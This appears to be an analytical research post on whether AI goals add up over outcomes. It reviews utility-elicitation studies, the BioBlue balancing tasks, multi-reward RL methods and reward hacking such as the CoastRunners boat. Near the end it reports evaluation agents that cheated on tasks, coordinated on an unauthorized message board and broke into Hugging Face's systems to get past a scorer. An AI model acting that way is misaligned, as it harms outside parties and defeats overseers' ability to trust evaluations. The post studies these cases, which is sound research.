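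A small average error can also hide violations of the independence axiom. Suppose that in Allais's example with a hundred tickets, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.15. The risky million then has an expected utility of 1.005, so a maximizer of expected utility prefers it to the sure million. It also prefers the big long shot (0.115) to the modest one (0.11). An agent that overvalues certainty by just 0.01 chooses the sure million but still takes the big long shot, which violates independence.

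Conversely, a large error wouldn't prove a violation. An agent could rank every lottery by expected utility but choose less reliably when the stakes are high. The fitted scale would then be compressed at the top, and the utilities of lotteries would no longer match the averages.

Even a perfect match would say nothing about how value adds up within a world, since the shoe-wearer would pass this test too.

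### What the exchange rates show about quantity

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the amount of a good, such as the number of lives saved in a particular country. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utility of N units. It often fitted very closely, and they left out goods for which it didn't. By comparing curves, they worked out how many units of one good were worth as much as a given amount of another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. If asked outright, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

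A single exchange rate makes sense only if the two curves have the same a. If a is 1 for both goods and b differs by 2.3, 10 units of one are worth 1 unit of the other at any scale. But if a is 1 for one good and 0.5 for the other, with the same b, then 10 units of the first are worth 100 of the second, and 100 units of the first are worth 10,000 of the second.

The shape of the fitted curve bears more directly on tiling. If a model gave every life the same score and added up the scores, its utility would rise in a straight line with the number of lives. GPT-4o's curve flattens instead. Taken at face value, this means that its stated preferences are not a sum over lives, and that each additional life adds less utility than the one before.

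But the curve may partly reflect how models handle numbers. GPT-4o may choose less consistently between 1,000 lives and 1,010 than between 10 and 20. Since the utilities are fitted to how consistently the model chooses, the curve would then flatten even if the model valued every life equally. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by offering the model a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 10 and saving 1,000. A model with logarithmic utility should be indifferent, while one that values every life equally should take the coin toss, which saves 505 people on average.

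In a similar experiment on time, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a delayed payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Such a curve describes the weights on different times, so it is compatible with a goal that is a weighted sum over times. Each option contained only one payment, so the experiment couldn't show whether a payment in March affects the value of one in June.

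### Does one utility function fit?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software. In each case, the new utilities correlated strongly with the original ones.

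The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by choosing the same letter regardless of the order. They count this as a 50–50 preference, which made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

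This explanation is plausible, but a fixed answer might also mean that the model can't compare the options. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it kept answering "A" at $2,900, $3,000 and $3,100, its preferences would be incomplete, and averaging over the two orders would hide this.

More recent models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Random guessing would get half right. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

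In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that one noisy utility function produces language models' choices. They gave seven models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person to sacrifice when a runaway car can't avoid hitting someone.

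Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. If each item has a fixed score plus the same kind of random noise, the model must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

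Chawla and colleagues think a model may switch between several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. They estimated how many rankings were needed to explain each model's choices. In the runaway car task, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five. A single ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

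Some of the extra rankings may reflect ignorance rather than rival values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also took about five rankings, even though only one ranking is correct.

The results also don't strictly rule out the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own amount of noise. If answers about A are much noisier than answers about B and C, a single utility function can still produce choices that break the 80% rule. But it can't produce a cycle of majority choices like GPT-OSS 20B's. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Choosing between 50 similar people is much harder than choosing between a kayak and an asteroid impact, and Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models.

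Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used dollar amounts instead of choices. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. For example, if two rooms have the same price but are worth $200 and $150 to someone, raising the price of the better room by $50 should make her indifferent. The models' answers to the two kinds of question persistently disagreed, and averaging the answers to repeated questions can't remove the disagreement.

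The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the inconsistency may lie in their estimates and not in any goals of their own. Ford and colleagues also let each item have any value, without assuming that this value was the sum of the values of the item's features. Their negative result therefore suggests that there was no single utility function to decompose, and it isn't evidence against additivity over features in particular.

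### Risk and the independence axiom

Some experiments test the axioms of choice more directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out tests of whether language models satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests six conditions on choices between portfolios. Most models came close to perfect completeness, and they preferred portfolios that offered better chances of higher payoffs. An agent that follows Buchak's theory would do that too, so this result can't distinguish her theory from expected utility theory.

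The models satisfied the independence of irrelevant alternatives less well than the other conditions. Someone breaks this condition if she prefers tea to coffee but switches to preferring coffee when she hears that there is also juice. Despite the similar name, it is different from the independence axiom, and an agent could obey either one while breaking the other.

Researchers usually test the independence axiom by scaling down the probabilities. Someone chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires picking the same prize both times. People often switch from the $3,000 to the $4,000. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review in which 78%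 of 143 studies found evidence consistent with this switch.

Random errors can produce a weaker version of the same pattern. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility with some noise, and chooses the sure $3,000 in 80% of trials. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four. With the same amount of noise, the agent then chooses the smaller prize only about 58% of the time, although its preferences haven't changed. Language models also answer inconsistently, so a shift from 80% to 58% wouldn't show that a model violates independence, but a shift from 80% to 30% would be much harder to explain as noise.

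Even a clear reversal doesn't show which axiom has failed. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), an agent that shows Allais's pattern may violate independence, but on the philosopher Isaac Levi's analysis it may instead obey independence and be unable to fully rank its options.

Language models' choices are also hard to interpret because their training data includes a great deal about how people gamble. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with infinite expected value for which people will pay only a modest sum. A model that also bids a modest sum may be risk-averse or may be repeating the usual human answer, so the paper tests whether the model's bids stay coherent when the structure of the game changes.

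*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes another test for imitation. Researchers told models how people had responded to six coin-toss lotteries, for example that about 60% had accepted one and nearly everyone had rejected another. They told some models that the study had 10,583 participants and others that it had 43. The models then made their own choices. If the reported majorities change a model's answers, those answers are poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

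A model's attitude to risk also depends heavily on its training, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they made Qwen3-8B more cautious.

### Models that must balance two needs

One-off choices can't show what a model does when it pursues a goal for a long time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this longer-term behavior in two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. After every step, the model saw its rewards and the new state of the simulation.

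| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable harvest | Take potatoes from a stock that regrows more slowly as it shrinks | GPT-4o mini took too few and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many |
| One need | Keep a quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models pushed one quantity far above its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
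| Two harvests | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods, each with diminishing rewards | Both models tended to collect one good and neglect the other |

The failures often began after a long period of good behaviour. In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly until step 42, then kept adding to the second quantity, which was 232 above its target of 100 by step 96. In another run, the excess reached 10,984. With two harvests, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with balanced amounts but put all ten units into the first good from step 11 onwards, and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the rewards were logarithmic, one more unit of the second good would by then have been worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the first.

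Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an accompanying post written with Datta Gupta, they explain that averages would make the behaviour look more balanced than it was, because the failures start at different steps and don't always favour the same good. This is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could still have counted how many runs failed. The examples show that such failures happen, but without that count we have to take the researchers' word that they were systematic. Telling the models that it was beneficial to balance the two harvests helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

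Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations for the failures. The models may imitate their own recent actions instead of following their instructions. They may fall back on maximizing because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. Their training may have combined different rewards linearly, which makes it acceptable to sacrifice one objective for another. Or long repetition may push their internal activations into an unusual state, a little like boredom or stress in people. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours imitation, but leaves open why the failures occur only when there is more than one objective.

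The logs fit imitation better than a desire for more. When GPT-4o mini let one quantity reach 10,984 above its target, its requests went through amounts such as 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 and reached 325 by the end. The supply was unlimited, so an agent that wanted as much as possible could have requested a million units at once. Adding 5 each time looks much more like continuing a number sequence. Linear rewards don't explain the uneven harvests very well either. If every unit of either good were worth the same, ten units of one would be no better than five of each, so the models would have had no reason to abandon an even split.

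Researchers could check this by removing the record of earlier actions, which the models didn't need for these tasks. If a model balanced both goods when it saw only the current totals, then imitation probably caused the failures. Repeating the experiment with newer and larger models would also help.

The tasks rewarded each objective separately, so even a model that balanced them perfectly could have had a goal that sums over components. The failures cast doubt on whether the models respond properly to satiable components and diminishing returns.

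### A direct test of additivity

To find out whether a model's goal adds up over two things, one has to compare the value that A adds when B is absent with the value it adds when B is present. If U is the model's utility, additivity requires

U(A and B) − U(B) = U(A) − U(neither).

Utilities fitted from how reliably a model chooses one option over another can't show whether its goal is additive, because stretching or compressing the utility scale can make an additive goal look non-additive, or the reverse. Lotteries like the gardener's avoid this problem. An experimenter can offer the model a choice between two lotteries. The first gives it both A and B with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The second gives it only A or only B, depending on a coin toss. The experimenter then varies p until the model is indifferent between the two. If the model's goal is additive, that should happen at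 exactly 50%.

The table gives three invented examples, in which having neither is worth 0 and having both is worth 1.

| Goal | A alone | B alone | A adds without B | A adds with B | Indifferent when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Left and right shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial substitutes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 75% |

If researchers asked 200 times at each value of p, with each option first in half of the trials, an indifferent model would usually choose each option between 43% and 57% of the time because of random variation. A model that always answered "A" would choose each option 50% of the time at every value of p, so researchers could easily distinguish it from one that was indifferent only at p = 50%.

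The test also requires the model to treat lotteries as expected utility theory recommends. Suppose an agent had the additive goal in the table but followed Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². It would value "one or the other" at 0.45 and be indifferent when p was about 67%, so A and B would look like partial substitutes. Researchers would therefore have to use the same outcomes to check whether the model violates independence.

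None of the main experiments on utilities or balancing makes this comparison. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a utility on its own, Ford and colleagues treated each flight or room as a single item, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose rewarded each objective separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose do plan a task with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes. That task would test whether a model can pursue a non-additive goal it is given, whereas the lottery test measures whether the model's own preferences are additive.

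To test the kind of additivity that tiling requires, A and B should be copies of the same thing in distant places, such as a library in Peru and an identical one in Laos. Researchers could increase the stated number of such libraries that already exist elsewhere from none to a million, and check whether one more is still worth as much to the model relative to something unrelated, such as curing one patient.

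## Rewards with several parts, and what deployed agents did

One reason to suspect that an AI's goal is a sum is that developers usually train it on one. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each step, and training adjusts the system to make the expected total as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of γ, the total is

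r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The training objective is therefore decomposable over time. It is also decomposable over possible worlds, because training maximizes the expected total.

### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which says that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth that the paper calls temporal γ-indifference.

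The fifth axiom is about adding the same first step to two different histories. The extra step may shrink the difference in value between the histories or leave it unchanged, but it has to multiply that difference by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. If all five axioms hold, the value of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

When γ is the same for every step, this is the discounted sum above.

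The man who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, breaks the fifth axiom. Considered alone, a Thursday with wine is better for him than one without, but if both follow a Wednesday with wine, the Thursday without is better. Multiplying a positive difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it negative. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent should take different actions in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. No reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and action can express this task.

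If the agent satisfies only the first four axioms, we can still write its utility as a sum of rewards by letting each reward be the change in utility that a step makes, given everything that came before. But this works for any utility function over histories, including the wine drinker's, and the rewards no longer score each step independently of the steps before it.

Some sensible goals also break the independence axiom. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can while keeping the expected number of accidents at one a year or fewer. A fast plan makes 10,000 deliveries with two accidents, and a slow plan makes 4,000 with one, so the firm must choose the slow plan. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a strike will stop all work that year. The fast plan now has one expected accident, which is within the limit, and 5,000 expected deliveries, compared with 2,000 for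 the slow plan. The firm switches to the fast plan, although the strike affects both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same reversal.

### Why an additive reward needn't produce an additive goal

We can use the theorem to work out when a designer can express a goal as a reward, but not what goal a system will have after training on that reward. Suppose a warehouse trains a robot by giving it one point for each parcel it sorts, and 100 parcels arrive each shift. The robot might come to want as many sorted parcels as possible, or an empty table, or its supervisor's approval. With any of these goals, it could earn 100 points a shift. But a robot that wanted as many sorted parcels as possible would order more parcels if it could, while a robot that wanted an empty table would not.

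The reward also doesn't determine how broad the robot's goal is. If a shift has 100 steps worth one point each, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted total is about 63, and nothing that happens after the shift can change it. A robot that cared about parcels a thousand years from now would get no more reward than one that cared only about today's.

The training of language models is also less additive than the textbook formula suggests. Developers often give one score to a whole answer, and the algorithm then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the same credit, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains. The sum over steps then has only one term, which can depend on the answer in any way the developers choose. *LANG* (2026), for example, uses a reward of 1 if an answer is correct, in the right language and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in the wrong language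 therefore earns nothing, much as one shoe is of no use without the other. The training objective is still a sum over questions, but not over the three criteria.

### The boat that went in circles

A commenter compared the best-known example of an additive reward going wrong to Ngo's argument. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

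The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

The reward was linear in the number of hits. If each target had given points only once, the agent would have had to leave the lagoon to earn more. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless, roughly, they add points for progress and subtract the same number when that progress is lost. If the boat gained a point for each metre towards the finish and lost a point for each metre away from it, a full circle would earn no points overall.

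The agent that repeated one high-scoring lap forever was maximizing the reward OpenAI had given it. This is outer misalignment, so although the behavior resembles tiling on a tiny scale, it provides no evidence about whether goals drift towards simplicity. We also can't conclude that the agent valued targets in general, because it may have learned only how to steer in that lagoon.

### What happens to features that the reward leaves out

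OpenAI's reward left out the race, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but she gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so lowering any one makes room for more of another. The robot always gains from more of the features in its goal, and it keeps optimizing until it can't do any better.

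They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. The table adds invented starting values and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

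| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps the designers at first, because they have plenty of diversity and very little revenue. Past the middle row it hurts them, and they finish worse off than they started. If the omitted features could fall much further, the loss could be arbitrarily large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can happen with fairly ordinary preferences, when the person's utility and the resource limit are both additive and, roughly, each feature gives her less and less utility for the resources it uses.

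The damage doesn't depend on the goal being additive, because the proof works for any goal that always rises with the features it includes, such as revenue multiplied by engagement. The assumption that more is always better matters much more than additivity. If the score stopped rising once revenue and engagement had both reached 5, the system would have no reason to reduce diversity any further.

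Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted features unchanged. This guarantees that a higher score is also better for the person, provided the robot's goal correctly reflects how she values the features it includes. But the robot has to know which features to leave alone, and there may be very many.

The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. At each stage, the person tells the robot to increase whatever currently gives her the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, she would start with revenue and engagement and stop the robot when all four features reached 5. She is certain to benefit if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't prevent her from changing its goal. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.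 Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, at least in theory.

An imperfect reward can go wrong even if it omits nothing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if doing better on one can never mean doing worse on the other. It finds that this is almost impossible when an agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Expected reward is a sum over combinations of situation and action, with the reward for each combination multiplied by how often it occurs, so we can picture each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction in which it rises. If two arrows point in different directions, the agent can change its behavior in some way that raises one reward and lowers the other. Two rewards can therefore be unhackable only if they rank everything the agent could do in the same way or one of them is constant.

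A reward can also include something that the designers wanted only as a means. For example, a traveller goes to the station to catch a train, but a system that learned from her choices that stations are good in themselves might keep her there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

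### Training on several rewards at once

Developers usually want more than one thing from a language model, such as correct answers, a particular format and safe behaviour. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), they commonly combine these aims into a weighted sum and then have to prevent any one part from dominating training.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem with GPT-2, a small language model. The model had to write the next line of a conversation. It earned one reward for wording similar to a human reply, and another for having the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged its lines by several other automatic measures of quality and diversity instead of human ratings.

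As either reward rose, the quality of the lines first improved and then got worse. The researchers tried to stop each reward at its turning point by changing its weight during training. The weight increased when the reward was below its threshold and decreased when it was above, which in effect made each reward satiable.

Two versions of this method beat fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen the best fixed weights from ten runs. Setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high gave worse results. The method was also more stable than fixed weights when they trained the model for three times as long. As with any threshold, the weakness is that someone has to find out where more reward stops being useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the more general danger that strong enough optimization can turn small flaws in a reward into systematic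 exploitation.

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the totals are. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither reward. The scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately before adding them, so the scores are −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both.

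They tested both methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, a small model called DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, but its accuracy fell at first as this easier reward came to dominate. Accuracy then recovered, more fully with GDPO.

In a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect of the first reductions to one reward being harder to earn than the other.

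The arithmetic of the sum suggests why there might be a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short answer has a 10% chance of being correct and a long one has a 40% chance. With equal weights, the short answer has an expected reward of 1.1 and the long one 0.4. Halving the weight on length reduces the short answer's reward to 0.6, which is still higher than the long answer's. With a weight of 0.25, it falls to 0.35 and the long answer has the higher reward. On this account, lowering the weight doesn't change which answer has the higher reward until the weight falls below the gain in accuracy from a longer answer.

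Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With equal weights, the short answer in the invented example would then be worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the model would get more reward by writing the long one. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

| Further training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, with a reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
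| GDPO, with a reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, with a reward for short correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, with a reward for short correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this change, lowering the weight on length also steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as one would expect. The researchers got closer to what they wanted by replacing an additive reward for correctness and brevity with one that gives no credit for brevity in a wrong answer.

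Small changes to the algorithm can also cause a model to fail entirely on one component of its reward. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, rewarding it for correct calls and for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, none did, although accuracy at using the tools barely changed.

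Other researchers adjust the weights as training proceeds. *SAW* (2026) found that with equal weights on a similar task, the correctness reward soon stopped rising while the format reward was still changing. It proposes weights that depend on the stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards the model already earns reliably. Methods like these have no single set of weights that a model could adopt as its own.

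Training doesn't always worsen the features that the reward leaves out. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, and measured how often its code crashed or failed to compile. On one set of problems, the rate fell from 29.7% to 14.1% after GRPO training that rewarded passing tests and keeping correct answers short, although the reward didn't include a term for these bugs. Adding a reward for bug-free code lowered the rate to 3.9%. Code with these bugs rarely passes tests, so avoiding them helped earn reward even when the reward omitted them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model instead assumes that omitted features compete with rewarded ones for resources.

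### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

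Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software, and an automated scorer would decide whether it had succeeded. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get past that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

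This looks much more like the pursuit of a local target, such as "get a passing score on this task", than of a broadly scoped goal. An agent can fully achieve a local target, but may still take drastic actions if it can't do so by permitted means or isn't sure that it has succeeded. The AI that only wanted a car to be red had a similar reason to keep checking the paint. A commenter on an investigator's Planned Obsolescence post suggested much the same explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communication and concealment useful for that.

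One finding fits this explanation less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally avoid this. But some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others may have hoped to benefit from what the group learned, or may have picked up a habit of cooperating from human writing. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, and any of them would be compatible with a goal that ended with the evaluation.

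The evidence about motives is also limited. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but they were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and describe those agents as often unreliable. We also don't know which part of training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether developers can trace misconduct to particular reinforcement learning runs.

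We might learn little about tiling from even perfect transcripts of this incident. An agent that wanted only to pass would have cheated, but an agent that secretly wanted to fill the universe with squiggles would also have had a reason to, if it expected a high score to make its developers trust it with more. The two would act differently once passing was certain, but many agents in the incident had tasks they couldn't pass honestly. The evaluation also gave them nothing to copy, so it couldn't show whether they would value the millionth copy of something as much as the first.

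In a better test, agents would get tasks they could complete, reliable confirmation that they had passed, and spare computing power. An agent with only a local target should then stop. If it kept acquiring resources, researchers would still have to find out whether it wanted more of something or was continuing a habit from training.
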